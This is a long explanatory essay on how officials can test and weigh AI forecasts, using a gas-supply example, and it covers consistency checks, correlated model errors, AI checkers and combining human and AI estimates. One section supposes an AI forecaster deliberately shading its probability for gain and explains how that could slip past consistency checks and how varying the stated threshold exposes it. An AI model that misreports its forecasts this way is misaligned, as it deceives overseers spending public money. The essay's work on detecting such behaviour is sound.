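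People can learn lateral reading to some extent. *Teaching Critical Source Evaluation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 59 studies with 15,858 participants, reports that source evaluation skills don't develop naturally even in highly educated people. Teaching had small to moderate effects on average, and lateral reading was one of the more effective approaches. The effects of brief lessons may not last. In *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026), a trial with 2,666 German adults, training slightly improved how well people told good information from bad, but two weeks later the trained groups were no longer measurably ahead of the control group. Lessons for 2,288 Italian students produced no significant improvement. None of this research tested people whose jobs depend on getting the answer right, and they might practise more.

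### People and language models as judges of sources

Language models are fairly good at rating publishers. *NewsBench* (2026) compared an AI judge with experts who applied written guidelines. On a scale where 1 means the judge reproduced all the experts' labels, it scored 0.75 for the quality of sources and 0.95 for whether a state controls them. Revising the guidelines raised the experts' agreement with each other on source quality from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a model's ranking of eight news brands had a correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings, though with so few brands the true figure could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) reports that older models overrated or underrated outlets depending on the outlets' politics.

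A model that can rate publishers may still not use those ratings when it weighs evidence. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. Eleven of the 13 favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. But when a table from the same social media account appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's. When a single copy of the table was attributed to two different accounts, the models still preferred the government's, which shows that they were counting how often the text appeared when they should have been counting sources.

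Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Retraining one small model and adding a prompt about credibility removed nearly 80% of the effect. Schuster and colleagues made the models choose an answer without reasoning first, so current forecasting systems may do better.

The publisher mattered in this experiment but not in Lu and Zhang's, even though both used the same small model, Qwen2.5 7B. This may be because Lu and Zhang's forecaster condenses articles into bullet points before it makes a forecast, and the publisher's name was lost in that step. If so, a developer could help by keeping the source attached to every claim.

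People make the same mistake when several reports repeat one source. In the four experiments of *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the reports came from one primary source as when they came from several independent ones. According to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), later work found that people are better at recognising a true consensus if someone explains where the information came from and how the original sources reached their conclusions. An overseer might therefore judge the artillery story much better with a diagram of who got it from whom than with three links.

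People's ability to spot a false story by reading it is harder to compare. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 people, who rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news. If the ratings follow bell curves, the true story would get the higher rating in about 79% of random pairs of one true and one false story. People were also better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones. However, the experiments used false stories that fact-checkers had already debunked, and a routine report of troop movements may give readers fewer clues about whether it is true.

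Language models are even more likely to reject true stories, at least when asked directly. Zhang and Stadie's models labelled 98% of the fabricated passages as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. If one passage in a hundred is fabricated, only about 2% of the passages such a model flags will be fabricated. The models cannot check recent events from memory, so they often label real news as fabricated too.

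An overseer also cannot rely on writing style to judge a source. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish text by language models from text by people. Even if an overseer could tell whether a person or a model wrote a report, that would not be enough to show whether the report is true.

None of these experiments compared how well overseers and leading AI systems could work out the number of independent origins behind the same set of reports. AI systems should be good at some of this work, such as finding the earliest version of a story and comparing the wording of later ones. People have an advantage when the answer isn't online. The gas official can phone the grid operator's regional office and ask whether anyone has seen the guns.

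### What the institution should do and what to leave to the overseer

An individual official can't verify that an article comes from the news agency whose name is on it. Lu and Zhang argue that this check has to happen outside the language model, through signed news feeds and verified web domains, which a ministry or a vendor can set up once for all forecasts. These measures show who published a report but not whether it is true. A system that searches the open web will also find unverified pages.

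Filtering out suspicious articles also removes genuine material. When Zhang and Stadie had a model remove every passage it flagged as fabricated, the filter stopped nearly all the single fabricated articles but also discarded 34% of the genuine passages. When there was no false article, the filter changed 27% of decisions, compared with 18% when they reran the unfiltered system.

The institution also needs a rule for what happens when someone doubts a source. One of the systems that Zhang and Stadie rebuilt has a supervisor, a model that reviews ten separate forecasts before the system gives its answer. In 29% of the runs with a fabricated article, its output noted that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But the supervisor can replace the average forecast only when its confidence is high, and it did so in 10 of 300 runs. A ministry could make the same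 mistake if its analysts write "single source" in a footnote but the forecast stays the same.

*Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), an article for librarians who teach media literacy, argues that fact-checking techniques work but rely on people making the effort every time, so it recommends that people also change where their information comes from. For the official, this could mean that every forecast arrives with its main claims already traced to their sources and the copies grouped together.

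The overseer should then check only the claims that could change the decision, because a forecast can cite more sources than a person can judge well. FutureSearch's forecast about colds cited 212 sources, and Loth and colleagues found that people's judgements became less accurate after about 30 articles in a row. The official can ask the forecaster for the probability if the artillery story is false and the probability if it is true. Here they are 4% and 14%, on either side of the 8% threshold for the reserve, so the story is worth an afternoon of phone calls. For the storage site, the threshold was 2% once the official had counted the hardship to households. Both probabilities are above that, so the decision is the same either way and the official can leave the story unchecked.

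## Testing a forecast before the outcome is known

The gas official will know by April whether the flow stopped. A colleague deciding whether to build an import terminal needs the probability that the pipeline will still be running in 2040. The money will be spent long before anyone can check that forecast, and some of the most expensive decisions depend on forecasts like this. The colleague can still test the forecast now by comparing it with the forecaster's answers to related questions, other forecasters' answers, and the reasons the forecaster gives.

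### Consistency checks

Forecasts on related questions have to obey the rules of probability, and anyone can check whether they do without knowing what will happen. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed this as a way to find mistakes in systems that outperform people in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. When they rotated or mirrored certain positions, which makes no difference to who should win, its estimate of the chance of winning changed by up to 69%. A beginner can tell that at least one of the two estimates is wrong, though not which one.

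*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) defines ten checks, five of which are in the table. Here *A* stands for a stoppage of more than fourteen days, and *B* for artillery being near the pipeline.

| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1 | 7% that the flow stops, 90% that it doesn't |
| Paraphrase | P(*A*) is the same in any wording | 7% for "more than fourteen days", 10% for "over two weeks" |
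| Consequence | P(*A*) ≤ P(*C*) if *A* implies *C* | 7% for more than fourteen days, 6% for more than seven |
| Conditional | P(*B*) × P(*A* given *B*) = P(*A* and *B*) | 31% for artillery, 14% for a stoppage if it is there, 6% for both |
| Expected evidence | P(*A*) = P(*B*) × P(*A* given *B*) + P(not *B*) × P(*A* given not *B*) | 50% for artillery, 14% for a stoppage with it and 4% without, 7% overall |

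The last row matters most to the official. If the forecaster puts the chance of artillery at 31%, its other answers imply a 7% chance of a stoppage (0.31 × 14% + 0.69 × 4%), which matches its forecast. If it puts the chance of artillery at 50%, those answers imply a 9% chance of a stoppage, and the official should buy the reserve.

A system's answers vary a little from run to run, so small inconsistencies are normal. To measure how bad an inconsistency is, Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader who bets against the forecaster. The trader can move the forecaster's probability for a claim from *p* to *p*′, and earns ln(*p*′/*p*) if the claim is true and ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it is false. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

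Suppose the forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. The trader moves these to *q* and 1 − *q*, and earns

- ln(*q*/0.5) + ln(*q*/0.4) if the event happens
- ln((1 − *q*)/0.5) + ln((1 − *q*)/0.6) if it doesn't.

The guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal, at *q* = 0.449, where both are about 0.01. For any probabilities *p* for the event and *r* for its negation, the measure is

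−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *r*)) + √((1 − *p*)*r*)).

Paleka and colleagues count an inconsistency score of 0.01 or more as a failure. An error of the same size raises the score more when the forecasts are near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event an 89% chance of happening and a 1% chance of not happening, the two forecasts total ten points less than 100% and score 0.057.

The official can't rely on this cut-off. Forecasts of 7% that the flow stops and 90% that it doesn't score only 0.003, so they pass comfortably. Yet the second forecast implies a 10% chance of a stoppage, and the official would buy the reserve at 10% but not at 7%. A better test is whether the inconsistent answers fall on different sides of the decision threshold.

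### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Early language models often failed simple consistency checks. Fluri and colleagues found that in 11% of cases, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100%. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check more than half the time under a stricter cut-off of 0.01.

Recent models do much better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two simple checks. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models released since then and found that they almost always passed the simple checks. He also gave them a harder version of the expected-evidence check, in which the model must infer a hidden fact, such as whether a news source is careful, from records of the source's past reports. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed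 by less than two percentage points on average from the answers implied by their other probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when he reworded the questions, so asking again and averaging would not remove them.

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy on questions that had since resolved. Forecasters that did better on the conditional check also tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. The 0.92 is the highest of forty correlations (ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency) and the only one above 0.9, so it probably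 overstates how well that check would predict accuracy on new questions.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a similar relationship in a larger study, *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as a share price rising by more than a certain amount the next day, and calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee from each model's answers. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar staked, and the models' rankings on this measure and on Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. However, the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models may have seen the outcomes in training. More capable models are also likely to be both more consistent and more accurate, whether or not one improves the other. A ministry could still use consistency as an inexpensive way to screen vendors.

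The official already has a forecaster and wants to know whether to trust one answer. Potash's results are closer to this question, although he used invented puzzles with known answers instead of real forecasts. Within each model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. When the direct and implied answers were at least as far apart as 7% and 11%, the direct answer's error was two to five times as large as when they nearly agreed. Some of this link is unavoidable, because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. The check doesn't show which one is wrong, and the implied answer was closer to the truth only 39–49% of the time.

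Making a forecaster more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked a model related questions and adjusted the answers until they were consistent with each other. The system became more consistent on the checks they had chosen, but not reliably on other checks, and its forecasts were not reliably more accurate. The trader's calculation suggests one reason. Moving 50% and 60% to 45% and 55% improves the combined score of the two forecasts whatever happens. But if the event happens, lowering the forecast for it made that forecast worse, and the official may use only that one.

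Training also has mixed effects. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced a small model's violations of one check by 75% but increased its violations of the negation check by 46%.

Consistency is necessary for a set of forecasts to be right, but far from sufficient. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is also perfectly consistent.

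The way the official asks the questions also affects how consistent the answers are. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to one model together, its inconsistencies almost disappeared. An official who pastes the whole list into one conversation may therefore learn only that the system can make its numbers add up, so it is better to ask each question in a separate session. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the model's forecasts less consistent. One of the largest effects came from telling it the gut feeling of someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting.

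Andrews and Sarkar ran the same test on forecasts of share prices two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, compared with 0.2 cents for next-day forecasts, and was no larger at ten years than at two. The colleague planning the import terminal can therefore run these checks on a forecast for 2040, although nobody knows whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds that far ahead.

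### Comparing separately built forecasters

The official could also ask several forecasters the same question, but they should all answer on the same day. In Bright Line Watch's comparison, Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June and FutureSearch made some as late as 27 July, so a difference between their forecasts might only reflect six weeks of news.

Disagreement between forecasts is useful because the official can find out where it comes from. Suppose one system forecasts a 7% chance of a stoppage and another forecasts 12%. Both put the chance of a stoppage at 14% if there is artillery near the pipeline and 4% if there isn't, but the first puts the chance of artillery at 31% and the second at 80%. The systems disagree only about whether artillery is there, so the official can phone the region and ask.

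Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions. By the same formula, the three together were worth about 1.2 forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human crowds according to research that Spiro cites, would be worth about 2.1.

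These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two perfect forecasters who both gave 50% for a coin toss would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models can also seem to share errors just because some questions are hard for everyone. The models Spiro studied were also old and much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd.

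Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by looking at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had got wrong. With three wrong answers to choose from, two models guessing at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Pairs of the 71 models on one leaderboard picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that several models in live trading were all too optimistic about prices. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

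The official should choose a second forecaster partly for how differently it works from the first. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their average squared distance from the average forecast. If two forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the error only to the extent that the forecasts differ.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team included Grok 4, which ranked only third when used alone. Leaving it out lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, while leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because those two gave similar forecasts. The researchers chose the best team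 on the same questions they used to score it, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the gains.

### Changing the evidence and reading the reasons

The official can also remove a piece of evidence and ask for a new forecast. The forecast was 7% with one report of artillery, and it should fall to about 5% without that report. If it stays at 7%, the report may not have influenced the forecast, or another article may contain the same claim. The official has to remove every article containing the claim to find out how much it affected the forecast.

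This test can also show whether the forecaster's written reasoning mentions what influenced the number. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a small forecasting model 354 questions with news articles, then removed the articles one at a time. In 460 of 1,303 cases, this changed the model's stated confidence in its answer by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did when they reran the model with the same articles, so a person reading it would not have known that the article mattered. However, they measured text overlap, which could miss a small but important change of wording.

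The model disclosed the influence of a striking new claim much more often. When Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article, the model accepted and cited it on 81% of questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. As in Zhang and Stadie's experiments, the explanation will usually mention a dramatic false report, but the official can't assume that whatever it omits was unimportant.

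A stated reason can also be wrong. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list and explained that the show had been a big hit. But it chose the show in all 30 runs when the show was listed first, and in only 4 of 30 when it was listed last.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes how to test such explanations by changing the factor given as decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the forecaster attributes its 7% mainly to a ceasefire, the official can ask for a forecast that assumes the ceasefire has collapsed. If the forecast hardly changes, the ceasefire wasn't the real reason for the 7%.

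The model may not even have reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger model from the same family answer without writing any reasoning. It gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, with almost the same confidence, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. These models are small, and they received all their articles at the start. A system that decides what to search for as it reasons probably depends more on what it writes.

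People with access to a model's internal activity can also use a probe, a small program that estimates from that activity whether the model's answer is correct. Sarfati and colleagues trained one and found that when an article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. The official can't do this with a commercial system, but the vendor or an outside auditor might be able to.

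### Whether another AI can do the checking

Much of this work is too repetitive for a person. Paleka and colleagues ran most of their forecasters on 5,000 sets of related questions, which AI models had written and screened, and Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers. Machines can also improve on random sampling. In Fluri and colleagues' chess tests, a search program designed to make the inconsistencies worse found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did.

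AI checkers are less reliable when they have to judge whether an answer is correct. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and found that a grader overrates weaker models because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. This was often worse when the two models came from the same company. A grader also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong when it doesn't know the answer itself. A checker that is worse at forecasting than the system it checks could therefore raise many false alarms.

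Adding checkers may not help if they all miss the same errors. Suppose a forecaster's explanations contain 100 errors and each checker misses 20% of them. If the checkers miss errors independently, two of them would leave about four. But if every checker misses the same 15 errors, at least 15 will remain however many checkers are added.

This leads to the regress objection. If the official can't trust the forecaster without a checker, it isn't clear why they should trust the checker, and using a third AI to check the checker would raise the same question.

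An official arguably doesn't need to trust a checker whose findings are easy to verify. Finding a contradiction may take thousands of questions, but once the checker has found that the forecaster gives 7% to a stoppage and 90% to no stoppage, the official can see without help that the two don't add up to 100%. The official still has to confirm that the two questions are opposites. People break the rules of probability too, for instance by judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, but this task only requires them to recognise which answers should agree.

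People can also test the checker. A colleague could plant 20 known errors in old explanations and count how many the checker finds. If it finds 18, its true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 68% and 99%. It may do worse on kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models made the most similar errors. This counts against another possible reply, that the checker doesn't have to be reliable in general as long as it rarely fails on the same cases as the forecaster.

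The first reply seems to answer the objection for contradictions, invented quotations and faulty arithmetic, but not for questions such as whether the ceasefire will hold. If a second AI approves the first one's judgement about the ceasefire, that approval is another forecast, and the official should give it only as much weight as is justified by how independent the second AI is of the first.

### When the forecaster has a stake in the decision

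The errors so far have been unintentional, but a forecast can also be misreported for gain. Suppose the vendor earns a 1% commission whenever a customer buys a gas reserve, and its system estimates a 7% chance of a stoppage. If the system reports 9% instead, the official spends €40 million and the vendor earns €400,000. An AI system could also have its own incentive to misreport if its training rewarded it for what happened after its forecasts, as in the example of the bank run.

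A forecaster that deliberately shifts its probability by two percentage points loses almost no accuracy. Its expected Brier score rises by 0.02², or 0.0004. The official would need around 1,100 similar forecasts to notice the shift from the outcomes.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might expose dishonest answers, on the assumption that consistency is easier when telling the truth. The checks would catch a system that misreported only the final number, because its other answers (a 31% chance of artillery, and a 14% chance of the outcome with artillery and 4% without) would still imply 7%. If the system also raised the chance of artillery to 50%, its answers would imply 9% and pass every check. But its false claim would then be about whether the guns are there, which is much easier to investigate than a claim about the winter.

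A more direct test is to vary the stake. The official could ask the same question in separate sessions, saying in half that the ministry will buy the reserve above 8% and in the other half that it will buy above 12%. The threshold has no effect on whether the gas stops, so the forecast shouldn't depend on it. If single forecasts have a standard deviation of three points, fifty runs of each version would give the difference a standard error of 0.6 points (3 × √(2/50)). That is precise enough to detect shading of two points, and the hundred runs would cost $800 at $8 each.

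A difference would not prove that the system was trying to influence the decision. Andrews and Sarkar's model became less consistent when the person asking mentioned having savings in the company, although the model had nothing to gain. Whatever caused the difference, the official would know not to mention the threshold. Finding no difference would be reassuring only if the system couldn't tell that it was a test.

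The official can make shading harder by keeping the threshold secret, though a vendor that sells reserves could guess it from the prices. It is also worth paying for a second forecast from a company that earns the same whether or not the ministry buys. If the forecasts differ, the official can compare the two systems' answers about the artillery and the other inputs. A second forecast won't help if both systems rely on the same underlying model and the bias comes from that model.

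## Deciding how much weight to give one's own estimate

Suppose the gas official wrote down an estimate of 20% before opening the AI's forecast of 7%. The tests have turned up nothing wrong with the forecast, but the official still thinks the risk is higher. A weighted average of the two, with weight *w* on the official's estimate, is 7 + 13*w* per cent. This is above the 8% threshold for buying the reserve if *w* is more than 1/13, so an official who gives even a little weight to their own estimate would spend the €40 million.

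### The best weight in theory

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, worked out the best weight for two unbiased forecasts, meaning forecasts whose errors average zero. Let σA and σH be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the AI's and the human's errors, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The error of the weighted average then has variance

*w*²σH² + (1 − *w*)²σA² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσAσH.

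This is smallest when the human's weight is

*w* = (σA² − ρσAσH) / (σA² + σH² − 2ρσAσH).

Suppose the official's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, so σA = 1 and σH = 2. The AI alone has an error variance of 1, and the official alone has 4.

| Error correlation ρ | Official's best weight | Error variance at that weight | Error variance of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
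| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | −33% | 0.80 | 2.05 |

If an official's typical error is twice the AI's and their errors are independent, the best weight for the official's estimate is still 20%, which reduces the variance of the error by a fifth. The weight doesn't have to be exact, because any weight between zero and 40% gives a better forecast than the AI alone. A simple average gives the official 50%, which makes the forecast worse.

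If an official's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them, the official's estimate should get no weight. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that both estimates should get positive weight only if the correlation between their errors is less than the smaller error standard deviation divided by the larger. If the official's errors were three times as large as the AI's, the official's weight would fall to zero at a correlation of one-third.

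Beyond the break-even point, the best weight on the official's own estimate is negative. At a correlation of 0.8, whatever misleads the AI usually misleads the official even more. If the official's estimate is above the AI's, the AI's is probably too high as well, so the best forecast is lower than both. Using a negative weight is unwise without knowing ρ very precisely.

### Finding out one's own weight

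The formula also works for yes-or-no questions, with Brier scores in place of σA² and σH², if neither forecaster leans towards Yes or No overall. Suppose the AI scores 0.097, like the typical superforecaster on ForecastBench, and the official scores 0.138, like an average member of the public. The break-even correlation is then 0.84. If the actual correlation is 0.78, the best weight for the official's own estimate is 12%.

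Much of a correlation as high as 0.78 can come from luck that affects both forecasters, as with the correlations between AI models. Shared luck adds the same amount to each Brier score and to the covariance of the errors, so it cancels out of the formula. The correlation is informative only when compared with the break-even point from the same questions.

Giving the official's forecast a weight of 12% would improve the combined Brier score only from 0.0970 to about 0.0962. The official would also have to estimate that weight from past forecasts, and Claeskens and colleagues show that noise in such an estimate adds to the error of the combination. With fewer than about 115 past questions, the noise would on average add more error than combining the forecasts removes. The official would need about 460 past questions to be reasonably sure that the best weight was above zero.

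Economists have often faced this problem. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that Bates and Granger's optimal weights perform poorly in practice and that simple combinations tend to do better. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that methods that ignored correlations between forecasters did better than methods that tried to estimate them.

That advice can mislead an official who is much less accurate than the AI. With σA = 1 and σH = 2, an official who ignores a true correlation of 0.5 would give their own estimate a weight of 20%, which raises the variance from 1 to 1.12. A simple average would raise it to 1.75. Using the AI's forecast unchanged is the simple method that is hard to beat here.

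The choice of weight can still change the decision. The official's combined forecast is 8.6% with a weight of 12% and 7% with no weight. Both are close to the threshold, so a mistake is fairly cheap. Failing to buy the reserve costs an extra €3 million on average if 8.6% is right, and buying it wastes €5 million on average if 7% is right.

### When combining is safe

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a person must know about an AI to be sure that using its forecasts will help. In their model, the person knows how accurate their own forecasts are. The person also knows how those forecasts relate to the AI's, because an AI's answers are easy to collect, but does not know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth.

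They prove that some way of using the AI is guaranteed to beat ignoring it if two things hold. The AI's forecasts must have at least some minimum positive covariance with the truth, and its errors must not be positively correlated with the person's. If the errors might be positively correlated, a guarantee is possible only when

γ < δ × *s*.

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the two parties' errors, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and *s* is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. So the person can tolerate more shared error if the AI is better or the person is worse. Without this uncertainty, any new information in the AI's forecasts would be useful.

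The gas official has the opposite problem: the AI has a long record and the official may have none. The same mathematics applies with the roles swapped. Suppose the truth is scaled to have a variance of 1, and the official's estimates have a covariance of at least 0.5 with it. If 40% of the variation in the AI's forecasts is error, adding the official's view is safe as long as the covariance of their errors is below 0.2. If only 10% is error, the limit is 0.05. As the AI improves, the official's errors must covary less with the AI's for the official to be sure of helping.

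In practice, human and AI errors seem to be positively correlated. Byun and Wilder compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5 models and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.216 on the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.963 on ForecastBench. The ForecastBench figure is hard to trust, because the squared errors were 0.514 for the people and 0.451 for the AI, while always answering 50% would give 0.25. A prompt for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlation on the social science experiments to −0.338. With that prompt, the combined forecasts had a squared error of 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for recalibrated human forecasts alone. No other prompt they tried produced a negative correlation on either set of questions.

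Language models learn from human writing, so they may pick up human biases. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users and language models overestimated the likelihood of events in similar subject areas, though the comparison covered only five areas. An official who reads the AI's forecast before forming a view will also tend to share its mistakes, which is a good reason for the official to write down their own 20% estimate first.

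### Counting the same evidence twice

People who combine two sources often treat them as independent when they aren't, which psychologists call correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who does this with an AI's advice. The person and the AI each hold some of a large pool of equally informative clues. The person correctly judges how good the AI is but assumes that all its clues are new, and so counts the shared ones twice. The person's expected squared error is

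1/*T* + 2λτA/*T*², where *T* = τ0 + τH + τA.

The three τs measure how much information there is in what everyone knew beforehand, in the person's clues, and in the AI's clues, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

Suppose the AI has four times as many clues as the official, with τ0 = τH = 1 and τA = 4. The expected squared error is 0.50 for the official alone and 0.20 for the AI alone. If they share no clues, an official who uses the AI's advice has an error of 0.17, which is better than either alone. If the AI has all the official's clues, that error rises to 0.22, so it would be better to use the AI alone. The two options are equally accurate when the AI has 60% of the official's clues.

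Advice from a weak AI can make a person's forecasts worse than having no advice, but only if the person already has more than half of the AI's clues. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep double-counting the clues they share with it, the AI alone will eventually do best in every field. This conclusion depends on the double-counting, because in their model a person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never make the forecast worse. They leave measuring the overlap in real occupations to future work.

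The official can reduce the double-counting by separating the evidence behind their 20% estimate from the estimate itself. The estimate mixes information the AI already has (such as the history of the fighting), information it lacks, and mistakes. Suppose the official has seen an unpublished intelligence report that is twice as likely to appear in a winter when the flow stops as in one when it doesn't. If the report is independent of the AI's evidence, the official can double the odds in the AI's forecast from 7:93 to 14:93, which gives 13%. If the AI already had the report, the forecast should stay at 7%.

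An official who can't name anything the AI lacks might still improve the forecast by reading the same evidence differently. But this gain from averaging is small and hard to measure, so the official has much less reason to insist on a weight above 1/13.

### How people weigh advice

Psychologists study advice with judge-advisor experiments, in which a participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

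weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the official moves from 20% to 16% after seeing the AI's 7%, the weight of advice is 4/13, or 31%, and the weight on the official's own estimate is 69%.

In advice-taking experiments, people move their estimates about 30% of the way toward the adviser's on average. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting, and *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. One proposed explanation is that people know the reasons for their own view but not the adviser's. If so, we would expect people to discount AI forecasts less, because AI forecasters supply pages of reasons.

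*Context of advice* points out that even equal weighting gives too little weight to a more accurate adviser. Suppose the AI's errors have a standard deviation of σA = 1 and the official's have one of σH = 2. If the official gives their own estimate 70% of the weight, the error variance of the combined estimate is 2.05 when the errors are independent and 2.47 when their correlation is 0.5. Both are well below the official's variance of 4 without advice, but more than twice the AI's variance of 1.

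The 30% average also combines two habits. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people mostly either choose one of the two estimates or average them, and that averaging worked better. Averaging protects people who can't tell which estimate is better, but it loses this advantage when one party is known to be much more accurate. With independent errors, a simple average is more accurate than the AI alone only if the official's typical error is less than 1.73 times the AI's.

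People weigh estimates better when neither is their own. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's, even though they received the same feedback about past accuracy. The official could therefore give both numbers to a colleague, without saying which is whose, along with whatever is known about each forecaster's record.

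Whether people discount algorithms more than they discount other people depends partly on whether they have seen the algorithm make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), participants mostly had no such experience, and they gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received advice. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other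 people.

These findings are compatible, and both are concerning. A weight of advice of 45% is still far below the 80% or more that the official should give the AI in the example. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sometimes gives a low probability to an event that happens, so people may stop trusting it even though its forecasts are sound. Experience in the field doesn't prevent underweighting either, since Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

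### Advice from an AI that sometimes abstains

Experts might listen more to a system that doesn't always give advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with an AI's help. For one group, the AI withheld advice on two of the decisions. The researchers picked these two at random, but had told participants that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help. The other group always got advice. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

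| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

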